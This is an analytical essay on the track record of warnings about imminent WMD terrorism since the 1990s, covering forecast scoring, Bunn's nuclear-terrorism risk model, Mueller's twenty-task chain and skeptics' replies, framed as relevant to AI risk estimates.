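# Warnings of imminent WMD terrorism since the 1990s: their track record and what it implies for AI risk estimates

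## What counts as WMD terrorism and how a warning can be scored

Terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (WMD) is the use of nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons by groups or individuals outside any government to kill on a scale that guns and ordinary bombs rarely reach. Since the end of the Cold War, officials, commissions and scholars have repeatedly warned that such an attack was close. Terrorists have tried, and a few have killed people with poisons or germs, but none has caused the mass death that the warnings described. The record matters again because AI developers and governments now test whether AI systems could help someone build such a weapon, and must turn the results into an estimate of risk.

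Whether a warning failed depends on what it was a warning of, and the usual vocabulary makes that hard to pin down.

### Four weapons under one label

The neutral term is CBRN weapon: a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon of any size, however crude.

Chemical weapons poison people with substances ranging from common industrial gases such as chlorine to nerve agents such as sarin, which block an enzyme that the nervous system needs. *Global Trends*, the opening chapter of the 2005 edition of the proliferation atlas *Deadly Arsenals*, rates them as easy to make but limited in effect, since the damage covers a small area and the agent soon disperses. Biological weapons spread germs, such as anthrax bacteria or the smallpox virus, or toxins that living things produce, such as ricin from castor beans. Ricin cannot pass from one person to another, but a contagious germ could go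 on killing far from the place of release.

A nuclear weapon splits atoms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a chain reaction, and a single one can destroy a city. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a chain reaction. The best-known kind, the dirty bomb, does this with a conventional explosive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says in its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* that most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, and that the explosive would do more harm than the radiation. The agency prefers to call a dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption".

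A group that has an agent may also still be far from having a weapon. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, define a weapon as a harm agent paired with a means of delivery, and they show that two weapons with the same agent can differ greatly. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 by piercing plastic bags with sharpened umbrella tips, whereas the US Army's M34 cluster bomb could spread sarin over a broad area. States seldom make an agent without also working on delivery. For terrorists, delivery is often harder than getting the agent, so news that a group has obtained anthrax is weak evidence about how many people it could kill.

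In the strict sense, "WMD" covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons that can kill on a large scale. Ackerman and Jacome's definition also admits extreme social or economic damage. Under it, nuclear weapons always qualify, while the other three types qualify only with enough material and an effective means of delivery. Common usage is much looser. Federal criminal law (U.S. Code, 2020) applies the term to any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin, regardless of amount, and to any "destructive device", which includes ordinary bombs and grenades. A nuclear warhead and a letter containing ricin therefore fall under the same term. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, *Use Of Biological, Nuclear, Chemical Or Other Weapons Of Mass Destruction*, lists the 1993 World Trade Center and 1995 Oklahoma City bombings, which both used conventional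 explosives, alongside the Tokyo gas attack. In December 2025 a presidential order, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025), added illicit fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) cites a survey by the weapons scholar Seth Carus that found more than 40 definitions in circulation.

The term "WMD" is so loose that *Deadly Arsenals* abandoned it in its 2005 edition, and *Global Trends* gives the Iraq war as a reason. Before the 2003 invasion, talk of Iraqi "WMD" conflated the fear of leftover anthrax shells, which Iraq might well have had, with the fear of nuclear bombs, which it almost certainly did not have.

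The same merging allows a forecast to be scored as either right or wrong. A University of Maryland database that Ackerman and Jacome use holds more than 517 cases since 1990 in which non-state actors pursued CBRN weapons or tried to use them. Of these, 400 involved chemical agents and 18 were nuclear. Yet Ackerman and Jacome find that no non-state actor has ever carried out an unequivocal WMD attack. A 1995 prediction of "WMD terrorism" has therefore come true many times if cases like those in the database count, but not yet if only an unequivocal WMD attack does.

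The working definition of a *catastrophic WMD attack* here is a non-state attack in which the CBRN agent itself kills at least 1,000 people. Deaths from conventional explosives don't count, which matters because insurgents have packed chlorine into truck bombs, where the blast may cause most of the deaths. The figure of 1,000 is a convention, but it is well above the death toll of most terrorist attacks. *Terrorism and the use of weapons of mass destruction* (Schmid, 1999) lists the deadliest incidents from 1973 to 1998, and the worst is the burning of a cinema in Abadan, Iran, which killed 477 people. (The hijackers of September 11, 2001 later killed nearly 3,000 people without any CBRN agent.) A threshold based on deaths ignores injuries, panic and economic cost, which are most of what a dirty bomb would produce. One ambiguous case falls just before the period covered here. The gas leak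 at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984, and Ackerman and Jacome list it as possible sabotage.

### Why the worry grew in the 1990s

For decades, terrorists' choice of weapons seemed to fit the old truism that they want "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". The Soviet collapse then left nuclear material under doubtful security. Schmid reports that nuclear smuggling cases in Germany rose from 41 in 1991 to 267 in 1994, though 85 of the 1994 cases were frauds and only 19 involved a seizure of material. The 1993 World Trade Center bombers meant to bring down the towers, which Schmid estimates could have killed some 50,000 people. The sect that carried out the 1995 Tokyo attack had both the motive and the money for chemical and biological weapons. Writers began to describe a "new terrorism", often religious or apocalyptic, whose followers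 wanted to kill many people and had no constituency to offend by doing so.

Scholars already disagreed about how much any one of these events showed about the others. The political scientist Ehud Sprinzak, whom Schmid discusses, used "superterrorism" only for the strategic use of chemical or biological agents to kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. He argued that it had no causal connection to mass-casualty bombings or small poison attacks. If he was right, a rise in small attacks is not evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Schmid was less sure, because criminal networks might connect people and materials that had so far stayed apart.

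### What a warning commits its author to

A forecast can be scored only if it has resolution criteria, meaning a stated event, place and deadline that decide whether it came true. Many warnings lack one of these, often a clearly defined event. A forecast that terrorists will *attempt* a CBRN attack is far easier to fulfil than one that they will *succeed* in killing thousands, and a forecast that they will *threaten* an attack is easier still. In January 1999, President Clinton warned, in Schmid's paraphrase, that a group was "highly likely" to "launch or threaten" a germ or chemical attack on American soil within five years. An empty threat would have fulfilled this forecast, and by Schmid's account hoaxes far outnumbered real uses at that time.

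A warning without a deadline can never be proved wrong. Thirty years without an attack would not disprove the claim that "terrorists will one day use a nuclear weapon." A warning that an attack "may" or "could" happen can't be proved wrong either, even if it gives a date. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's parody of such forecasts, in which he confidently predicts that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow and is not wrong if they don't. The post also cites a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which most readers' interpretations of "real possibility" ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

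Such gaps can mislead the people a warning is meant for. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. The US joint chiefs of staff put its chances of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took it more hopefully.

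Conditional warnings need more care to score. The warning "There will be an attack within ten years unless the world acts" applies only if the world does not act. If governments act and no attack happens, the warning has not been proved wrong, because its condition was not met. If they act only partly, nobody can say whether the condition was met.

A forecast that assumes governments do nothing can differ widely from a plain forecast. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an attack within ten years at 60% if governments do nothing and 20% if they act, and thinks the two courses equally likely. Her plain forecast is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. A critic who treats the 60% as her plain forecast after a decade without an attack misstates what she predicted. Her supporters would also need separate evidence that government action worked before crediting it for the lack of an attack.

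### From a deadline to an annual rate

Dated forecasts still differ in their horizons, and "30% within five years" is hard to compare by eye with "50% within ten". The remedy is to convert each into an *annual hazard*, the rate at which the event is expected per year. Suppose that this rate, h, is constant, and that an attack is no more or less likely for having failed to happen so far. Cut the period into very short steps of length dt: the chance of getting through any one of them without an attack is 1 − h·dt. Multiply these chances together over T years and the product tends to exp(−hT). The probability of at least one attack is the remainder:

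P = 1 − exp(−hT), or, solved for the rate, h = −ln(1 − P) / T.

"More likely than not within ten years" means a probability of at least 0.5, which implies a hazard of at least 0.693 / 10, or 6.9% a year. Dividing 0.5 by 10 gives 5%, which is too low. At a hazard of 5% a year, the chance of an attack within ten years is only 39%, because some decades would have more than one attack. "30% within five years" is a slightly stronger claim, since it implies a hazard of 7.1% a year.

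| Stated probability | Annual hazard if within 5 years | within 10 years | within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 13.9% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 46.1% | 23.0% | 11.5% |

Earthquake mapping uses the same formula, and risk researchers have applied its logic to expert opinion. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2015) converts experts' ratings of how likely various global risks were to materialise over a decade into monthly rates. The formula assumes a constant rate, which is false for terrorism because groups rise and fall and technology changes. The conversion still works, since h is then the average rate over the forecast's window. But a rate from a forecast made in 2005 cannot be assumed to hold in the 2020s, when the groups and the tools are different.

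### Marking the forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores are averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the Brier score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. His version also adds the squared gap for "no rain", which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, gives the one-sided form used here. Under both versions, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. A forecaster who can't tell wet days from dry ones should state the base rate, which is how often it has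 rained in comparable past periods.

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance to an attack within some period gets a Brier score of 0.09 if no attack occurs and 0.49 if one does. The absence of an attack doesn't refute her forecast, which gave that outcome a 70% chance. A rival who said 5% scores better, but his forecast made the outcome only about 1.4 times as likely as hers did (0.95 against 0.70). If she had given 30% to each of ten unrelated events and none had occurred, that would be much stronger evidence against her forecasts, because the chance of such a run if they were right is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Ten warnings of the same attack in the same decade can't be counted this way, however many people signed them, because they all concern one event.

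The score has a worse defect for rare events. *The problem with the Brier score* (2004) points out that it hardly penalises forecasts that are far too low. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 1% a year. A forecast of 0% then has a better expected score (0.0100) than a forecast of 3% (0.0103). A logarithmic score would reverse that ranking, because its penalty is unlimited when an event forecast at 0% occurs. Until an attack happens, though, a 0% forecast gets a perfect score under either rule.

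Good forecasters' records elsewhere do not fill the gap. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments, in which some amateurs did remarkably well, deliberately used questions with likelihoods between 10% and 90% and answers that came soon. They expect the benefit of such methods to shrink toward zero as events get rarer, though neither they nor their critics know how quickly. In the critics' view, as they put it, finding out who is well calibrated on such events may take centuries. (A well-calibrated forecaster is one whose 1% events happen about 1% of the time.)

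The person sounding the alarm may not be aiming for accuracy, either. Tetlock and colleagues separate the forecast from the decision to raise an alarm, and illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical curves for very good forecasters on tournament-style questions. To catch 84% of real threats, these forecasters must also raise the alarm over half of the cases where there is no threat; to catch 99%, over nine in ten. How many false alarms to accept depends on how bad a miss would be, which is a value judgement. An official who thinks a 5% chance of losing a city is enough to justify a public warning will usually warn of attacks that do not come. Unless he states the 5%, nobody can tell whether he is being cautious or overestimating the risk.

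## The case that an attack was coming soon

The argument behind the warnings changed little between the late 1990s and 2010. Siegrist's *The Threat of Biological Attack* outlined the biological version, in which an attack requires a vulnerable target, someone able to strike, and the intent to do it. Few people doubted that large cities were vulnerable, so those who warned of an attack had to show that ability and intent had both grown since the Cold War, and that fear of retaliation would no longer deter attackers.

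In *Catastrophic Terrorism*, published three years before September 11, Carter, Deutch and Zelikow (1998) described such terrorism as "a contingency that could happen next month". John Deutch had run the CIA, Ashton Carter later became US secretary of defense, and Philip Zelikow later directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission. They judged the danger of weapons of mass destruction being used against America and its allies to be the greatest since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They argued that terrorists now had a wider range of motives and that American battlefield superiority was pushing enemies toward unconventional weapons. They also warned that Russia, which had material for tens of thousands of weapons, might be sliding into turmoil, and that drug traffickers, arms dealers and money launderers had built networks that terrorists could use.

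These were premises more than findings. The article came out of the Catastrophic Terrorism Study Group, a nine-month collaboration of faculty from four American universities, and most of it concerns how the US government should organise itself. In the planning memo *Plan for Meeting on January 28*, Zelikow (1998) reminded the members that they would focus on "policy responses, not the threat". The fuller defence of the premises came after September 11.

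### Motive, material and know-how

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, argued in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism* that unless governments changed course, terrorists would more likely than not destroy a great city with a nuclear bomb within a decade. He defended the argument step by step in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison 2009).

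He began with terrorists' intent, which most experts had misjudged before the Tokyo subway attack. In 2006, the scholar Brian Jenkins revised his 1975 line about people watching, writing that many terrorists now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and the 9/11 Commission found that al-Qaeda had been trying to buy or make nuclear weapons for at least ten years.

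Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who later ran the US Energy Department's intelligence office, took al-Qaeda's statements seriously as evidence. His *Al Qaeda's Religious Justification of Nuclear Terrorism* (2010) examined how the group's leaders publicly justified the use of such weapons, and it warned of a heightened risk of another attack. To explain the quiet years since 2001, his *Proliferation and Terrorism* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2010) argued that al-Qaeda picks the weapon that suits the target, however hard it is to get, and would rather wait than follow September 11 with something smaller. If so, the absence of small poison attacks was not reassuring. But a group that had failed or lost interest would have been just as quiet, so the lack of attacks was weak evidence for either reading.

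The case also rested on how easily terrorists might get nuclear material. Producing highly enriched uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of a nuclear weapons programme, and stealing it avoids that step. Allison cites a CIA judgement that stolen or purchased material would have cut the time Iraq needed for a bomb from years to months. Some research reactors running on highly enriched uranium were guarded by only a night watchman and a chain-link fence, according to Matthew Bunn, Allison's colleague at Harvard. The International Atomic Energy Agency had documented 18 seizures of stolen bomb-usable material, and Allison says none of it had been reported missing beforehand. If owners don't notice their losses, the seizures are a poor guide to how much has been stolen. The CIA director, Porter Goss, told the Senate in 2005 that enough Russian material was unaccounted for to build a weapon.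 He claimed only that he could not rule out theft, and the shortfall could as easily reflect Soviet bookkeeping.

The evidence on terrorists' know-how was more mixed than Allison suggests. He reports that Senator Joe Biden asked the main US weapons laboratories whether they could make a crude device from commercially available parts, and that they did so. But what their staff could do is weak evidence of what a terrorist cell could do. More relevantly, the US intelligence community thought al-Qaeda was capable of making a crude device *if* it could get the material. Bunn and Wier (2006) were more guarded in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*. They thought a capable, well-organised group with enough material "might well be able" to make at least a crude bomb, but that such an attack would be among the hardest for terrorists to carry out.

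Allison compared smuggling a bomb into the United States to smuggling cocaine. About 275 tons of cocaine a year reached Mexico on the way to the United States, and the authorities seized about 36 tons, or 13%. A group with only one bomb couldn't recover from losing it the way a drug smuggler can recover from losing a load, but at that seizure rate a single load would still get through about 87% of the time.

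### Attackers without a return address

During the Cold War, the United States relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent nuclear attack by states, which have territory and governments to lose. That threat may not deter a clandestine group, because the group may have neither, its members may be willing to die, and its victims may not know whom to strike.

Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the Navy, argued that biological weapons made this worse. His *Catastrophic Bioterrorism* (2003) compared the September 11 hijackings with the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn. The hijackers had used up trained pilots and the advantage of surprise, and passengers on the fourth plane were already fighting back. Someone with an effective germ weapon could probably make more of it, strike a second city before anyone noticed the first attack, and perhaps never be found. Danzig called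 this ability "reload" and thought it made the letters a more serious sign of national vulnerability than the hijackings, though they killed far fewer people. His argument assumes, however, that a group has already made an effective weapon, which he grants is a technical challenge.

The claim that nobody can deter terrorists was too sweeping. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005/06) argued that governments can deter even highly motivated terrorists from certain courses of action by putting their political goals at risk, rather than their lives or liberty. Deterrence could also work on a group's suppliers, though those who warned of an attack disagreed about how likely states were to supply weapons. President George W. Bush called rogue states "clearly the most likely sources" of such weapons for terrorists. Bunn thought a state very unlikely to hand over a bomb, because investigators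 might well trace the material back and the retaliation would almost certainly remove the government responsible. Bush's view implied that the remedy was to confront hostile states, which helped justify the invasion of Iraq, while Bunn's implied that it was to lock up the material.

Danzig later separated two claims that many warnings combined. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* (Danzig, 2009), he called al-Qaeda a *threat*, which governments could and probably would eliminate, and society's exposure to biological weapons a *risk*, which would outlast al-Qaeda and grow. Nuclear controls work tolerably well because there are few things to control, but he wrote that trying to control germs the same way was like "attempting gun control when guns grew on trees". A decade without an attack is evidence against a forecast that al-Qaeda will soon use a germ weapon,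 but much weaker evidence against Danzig's claim, which is mainly about a hazard that rises over decades.

### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

All of this supports the view that an attack was possible. Whether one was coming *soon* depends on how often capable groups try and how often they succeed, and few of the people who gave warnings tried to estimate either. Bunn (2006) did so in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*.

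Bunn supposes that a small number of groups want a nuclear bomb and have some chance of getting one. In any year, each group may make a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one. The attempt takes one of four routes: theft by outsiders, theft with an insider's help, purchase on the black market, or supply by a state. A group that succeeds must still make the bomb work, then deliver and detonate it. He offers the following values as "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to substitute their own.

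| Input | Value | Evidence that Bunn discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 2 | He puts the number at one to two: al-Qaeda and possibly some Chechen terrorists |
| Chance that a group makes an attempt in a given year | 0.3 | Three to six known attempts in fifteen years, plus an allowance for undetected ones |
| Outsider theft: share of attempts, chance of success | 0.2, 0.2 | No confirmed terrorist raid clearly meant to steal a weapon or material, but some very weakly guarded sites |
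| Insider theft: share, success | 0.3, 0.3 | Several confirmed thefts, none apparently instigated by terrorists |
| Black market: share, success | 0.3, 0.2 | Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried it; no known case of stolen material came close to a sale to a real buyer |
| State supply: share, success | 0.2, 0.05 | No historical evidence of an attempt; a supplier would fear retaliation |
| Turning the material into a working bomb | 0.4 | A 1977 US government study that thought a small group might manage it |
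| Delivering and detonating the bomb | 0.7 | Border detection is weak and smugglers can avoid it |

The first step is the chance that an attempt obtains a weapon or material. Multiply each route's share by its chance of success, and add the results:

0.04 (outsider theft) + 0.09 (insider theft) + 0.06 (black market) + 0.01 (state supply) = 0.20

(The published equation gives state supply a 0.5 chance of success. This is a misprint, since only the 0.05 in Bunn's list of values gives his result.) The chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is then 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, or about one in eighteen. Two groups with a 0.3 chance each make 0.6 attempts a year on average, so:

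Chance of an attack in one year = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

Chance of an attack in ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29

Bunn's arithmetic is correct. His 29% chance over a decade corresponds to an annual hazard of about 3.5%, half the minimum implied by Allison's "more likely than not". Bunn noted that 29% was, coincidentally, also the average answer in Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of security experts. Allison later cited the two figures as "identical", treating the match as support for both. The match doesn't corroborate either figure, because other inputs that Bunn would have found plausible give a different number.

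### Which inputs matter most

The main inputs to Bunn's formula are the number of groups, the attempt rate, the overall chance of getting material, the chance of making a bomb and the chance of delivering it. They multiply together, so halving any one of them lowers the ten-year figure from 29% to about 16%. How much an input matters therefore depends mainly on how far it could plausibly be from the value Bunn chose.

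By that standard, the number of attempts deserves the most suspicion. Bunn calculates that three to six known attempts by two groups over fifteen years imply a rate of 10% to 20% per group per year. He used 30% because some attempts may have gone undetected. With the observed rates, the ten-year probability is between 11% and 21%. With the lowest observed rate and one group instead of two, it is under 6%. The number of groups can also fall to zero, which no other input is likely to do. Bunn thinks a reasonably strong case can be made that it was zero from the start of the nuclear age until the late 1980s. If governments destroyed al-Qaeda and no other group took its place, his formula would give a risk of zero, no matter how poorly uranium was guarded.

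The way Bunn's model divides attempts among the four routes has little effect on its result. Insider theft contributes the most, 0.09 of the 0.20 average chance of success. But if every attempt went through the black market, the route that both known groups had tried, the result would still be 29%, because Bunn gives that route a 20% chance of success, the same as the average for all four. He concedes that 20% may seem too high, given how many sellers have offered worthless goods as bomb material, but expects hand-held detectors to make buyers harder to cheat. Neither known group obtained bomb material. If the true chance of success were 20%, three failures in a row would happen 51% of the time, and six in a row 26% of the time. The record is therefore consistent with Bunn's figure, though a much lower one would fit it better.

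The 0.4 probability of making a bomb has even less evidence behind it. Bunn could cite expert opinion that a group *could* make one, but nothing that shows how often one would. Errors like these compound. Assuming one group and halving the attempt rate, the chance of getting material and the chance of making a bomb gives a ten-year figure of 2%. Each of these changes is defensible, but so are changes in the opposite direction. Bunn thought assumptions similar to his would support anything from 30% to 50%.

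Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, went further and argued that the relevant experience is too thin to give a meaningful probability. They also objected that Bunn has to supply the routes terrorists will take, although terrorists choose their routes in response to defences and a useful model would work out those choices. If governments made insider theft impossible and groups abandoned those attempts, the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to 17%. If the groups instead moved those attempts to the other three routes in proportion to Bunn's shares, it would fall only to 24%. Bunn acknowledged that adversaries adapt, but users of his equation have to guess how.

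Downes and Hobbs still valued the model for locating disagreements, and it served Bunn's purpose of comparing policies. He estimated that better security at nuclear sites could cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%. This assumes that upgrades halve the chance of success for both kinds of theft, cut it by 40% on the black market, and discourage a fifth of attempts. His other example is a counterterrorism campaign that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the chance of success of the rest by 40%. This would lower the risk to about 15%, nearly the same as better security would. Bunn gave the figure as 9.4% because he applied the 40% cut twice.

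### A small chance of an enormous loss

Those who warned could make their case with a probability below 29%, because the consequences of an attack would be vast. Cold War planners had learned, as Allison puts it, that "risk equals likelihood times consequences". He estimates that a nuclear bomb in midtown Manhattan at noon on a workday would kill half a million people within half a mile of Times Square. Blocked ports and failing markets would then spread the damage worldwide.

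Bunn put the cost of one attack at $4 trillion, including part of the economic aftermath. His 29% probability of an attack per decade therefore implies an expected loss of $1.17 trillion per decade, or more than $100 billion a year. Some analysts thought the probability was closer to 1%, but even that implies an expected loss of $40 billion per decade, or $4 billion a year. That is enough to justify paying for many locks and guards and for moving uranium out of weakly protected reactors. On Bunn's figures, a successful theft would carry a 28% chance of an explosion (0.4 × 0.7), so the expected loss would be $1.12 trillion before anyone had built a bomb.

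This part of the case holds even if an attack is unlikely, so a decade without one weakens it much less than it weakens Allison's forecast. But it does depend on how much of the risk prevention removes, because the expected loss is the value of removing all of it. If the risk is 1% per decade, a programme that halves it is worth $20 billion. If the risk is 29%, a programme that cuts it to 16% is worth about $540 billion.

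Allison went too far in calling the difference between a 1% and a 20% likelihood "relatively insignificant" for deciding how to respond. By his own formula, that difference changes the expected loss twentyfold. He is right that the exact figure hardly matters for measures worth taking even at 1%, and he believed that a "feasible, affordable checklist" of such measures could reduce the risk to zero. But the figure matters a great deal when considering a response as drastic as war.

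Mowatt-Larssen asked for more than an expected-loss calculation can support. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he accepted that the odds were "stacked against" a terrorist acquiring a nuclear bomb, and he appealed to both probability and consequences. Yet he concluded that governments must deny terrorists "any possibility, however remote" of a nuclear or large-scale biological attack on a city. Taken literally, that sets no limit on spending, since no amount of money removes every remote possibility. The same demand could be made on the same budget for other remote catastrophes, and governments can only choose between them by estimating how likely each one is.

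## The skeptics' case and the replies to it

The skeptics disputed the likelihood of an attack for different and sometimes incompatible reasons. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, thought terrorists could not make an effective germ weapon. Ehud Sprinzak thought a few of them could, but hardly any would want to. The political scientist John Mueller doubted both that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack and that they wanted to. Skeptics also criticized the warnings themselves, arguing that official assessments contained little evidence about real groups and that the people issuing warnings had reasons to exaggerate. A reply that refutes one of these arguments may not affect the others.

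### Germ weapons and practical skill

In 2005 William Frist, a physician and the US Senate majority leader, said that a few technicians "of middling skill" with a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment could mount a major biological attack. Leitenberg called this a travesty in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005). A group has to obtain the right strain, handle it correctly, grow it so that it keeps the necessary properties, store it, scale up production and disperse it. Governments with large laboratories struggled with dispersal. The American and British programmes tried for years to make an aerosol of plague and failed.

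Leitenberg also objected that officials inferred what terrorists might do from what states had done. Once the whole subject was called "bioterrorism", he argued, it was easy to credit small groups with the Soviet Union's abilities. When Danzig wrote that a kilogram of anthrax had the potential to kill hundreds of thousands of people, Leitenberg replied that 50 kilograms might kill anywhere from nobody to 95,000, depending on the product, the weather and the means of delivery. Danzig's word "potential" also allowed for failure, but readers were likely to remember only the large number.

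Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied past state weapons programmes, argues that the main difficulty is hands-on skill, much of which scientists learn by working beside people who already have it. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) describes a case that fits her argument. The head of Aum Shinrikyo's germ programme knew from a published paper of a technique that might have solved one of the cult's main problems. A postdoctoral researcher at the laboratory behind such work had failed at it for six months and had to go to Paris for training. The programme head told colleagues he had managed it in two weeks, but the cult never had a virulent strain of anthrax.

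The anthrax letters of 2001 are the obvious counterexample, since whoever sent them had made a very good anthrax preparation. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, who had worked for 27 years at the US Army's infectious disease institute. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, treats the letters as an outlier, because the success of a trained insider with virulent strains and ideal working conditions is little evidence of what al-Qaeda could do. That is a fair answer to warnings about al-Qaeda, but not to warnings about non-state attackers in general, which would cover insiders too. The distinction matters because, by Leitenberg's own figures, the number of potential insiders has grown. He estimates that before 2002 probably fewer than 500 Americans in fewer than fifty laboratories did relevant work. By 2011–2013, after a huge increase in biodefence spending, there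 were about 15,000 researchers at 350 institutions, and he thinks the growth raised the risk of a similar incident.

Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity analyst, offered a different reply in testimony to Congress in 2005. He accepted that terrorists' present abilities matter for judging whether an attack is near, but argued that defences take years to build and that the spread of biotechnology would "inevitably" bring biological weapons within terrorists' reach. Leitenberg answered that "inevitably" means a longer time than "several" years. Events so far have supported Leitenberg. In 2018 he found one real advance by a terrorist group since Aum: in 2015 the Islamic State (ISIS) made small amounts of poor-quality sulphur mustard, a chemical agent used in the First World War. He found no comparable advance in biological weapons.

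Epstein gave no date, however, so the years without an attack cannot refute him. Leitenberg himself says that advancing biotechnology will not drive terrorists' efforts until they recruit people able to use it. His argument depends on a shortage of skilled people, so it would weaken if the skill became easier to get.

### Mueller's twenty tasks

In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) quantified the difficulty of a nuclear attack. He took the route that most analysts considered most likely, in which a group obtains highly enriched uranium and builds its own bomb, and divided it into twenty tasks. Failure at any one of them ends the attempt. The first seven concern the uranium, from finding a poorly guarded source and corrupting insiders to smuggling the material across a border. The next eight concern the workshop, where a skilled and loyal team must build a device it cannot test, without alerting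 police, neighbours or relatives. In the last five, the group moves the bomb to its target and sets it off.

If the chance of success at each task is p, given success at all the earlier ones, the chance of completing all twenty is p²⁰. At 50% per task, which Mueller considers absurdly generous to the terrorists, that is 1 in 1,048,576. At one in three, which he thinks somewhat more realistic, it is 1 in 3,486,784,401. Both figures are per attempt, so they cannot be compared directly with a forecast for a year or a decade.

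Bunn's model, described above, gives each attempt a 5.6% chance of success, about 59,000 times Mueller's higher estimate. It also puts the number of attempts at about six per decade. The table uses that number with a range of values for p.

| Chance of success at each task | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in six attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 581 million |
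| 50% | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 175,000 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| 86.6% (matches Bunn) | 5.6% | 29% |
| 90% | 12% | 54% |

The disagreement between "vanishingly small" and 29% per decade thus comes down to whether terrorists succeed at a typical task half the time or seven times in eight. Nobody has the data to tell which rate is right. Mueller calls his exercise tentative, or perhaps just illustrative. It best illustrates how much a long chain of tasks magnifies differences in the guessed success rate for each one.

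The estimate also depends on how many tasks the analyst divides the plot into. Mueller says that his fifth task, which requires among other things that the uranium be neither fake nor part of a police sting, could as easily be three. At 50% each, that change would make the estimated probability of an attack four times lower. Mueller reports that Brian Jenkins used three barriers at 50% each and got 12.5%. Michael Levi, another analyst of nuclear terrorism, used ten at 80% and got about 10%. A fixed percentage per task makes no sense unless the tasks are of comparable size, and nothing in Mueller's method ensures that they are.

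Mueller's list is still a useful corrective to Bunn, who assigns a single probability of 0.4 to turning material into a working bomb. Bunn and Mueller differ most on this step. At 50% each, Mueller's eight workshop tasks have a combined probability of 1 in 256. Only two of the eight are mainly about engineering. Most of the others are about loyalty and secrecy over months or years, which a reader of Bunn's 0.4 could easily overlook.

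Critics of the chain rightly object that its tasks are not independent. A cell that can keep a secret from its relatives can probably keep it from the police. With six secrecy tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of passing all six is 1 in 64 if the tasks are independent. It rises to 1 in 2 if half of all cells are disciplined enough to pass every task and the other half fail every one.

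Mueller concedes that some tasks may be linked, and notes that a link can also hurt the terrorists, since a group that recruits for loyalty may have to settle for less skill. He then argues that links hardly matter, because even if they improved the odds of 1 in 3.5 billion a thousandfold, the odds would still be 1 in 3.5 million. But links could improve the odds by much more than that. Suppose one group in ten succeeds 90% of the time at every task, while the other nine succeed about 46% of the time. The average is still 50%, yet the chance for a group picked at random is now 1.2%, more than ten thousand times Mueller's one in a million, almost entirely because of the one capable group.

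So the independence objection invalidates the estimate, but it does not show that a group that capable exists. Aum and al-Qaeda were the best candidates, and neither obtained bomb material.

Allison thought that some of Mueller's tasks were unnecessary. A group might not need a technically skilled team waiting in the target country, for instance. He also pointed out that some tasks come before any attempt to get material, so a group making such an attempt has already completed them, and their success rate is 100%. This is right if an "attempt" starts with trying to get material, as it does in Bunn's model. Combining Bunn's attempt rate with Mueller's full chain would count the early failures twice, because they are already part of the reason there are so few attempts.

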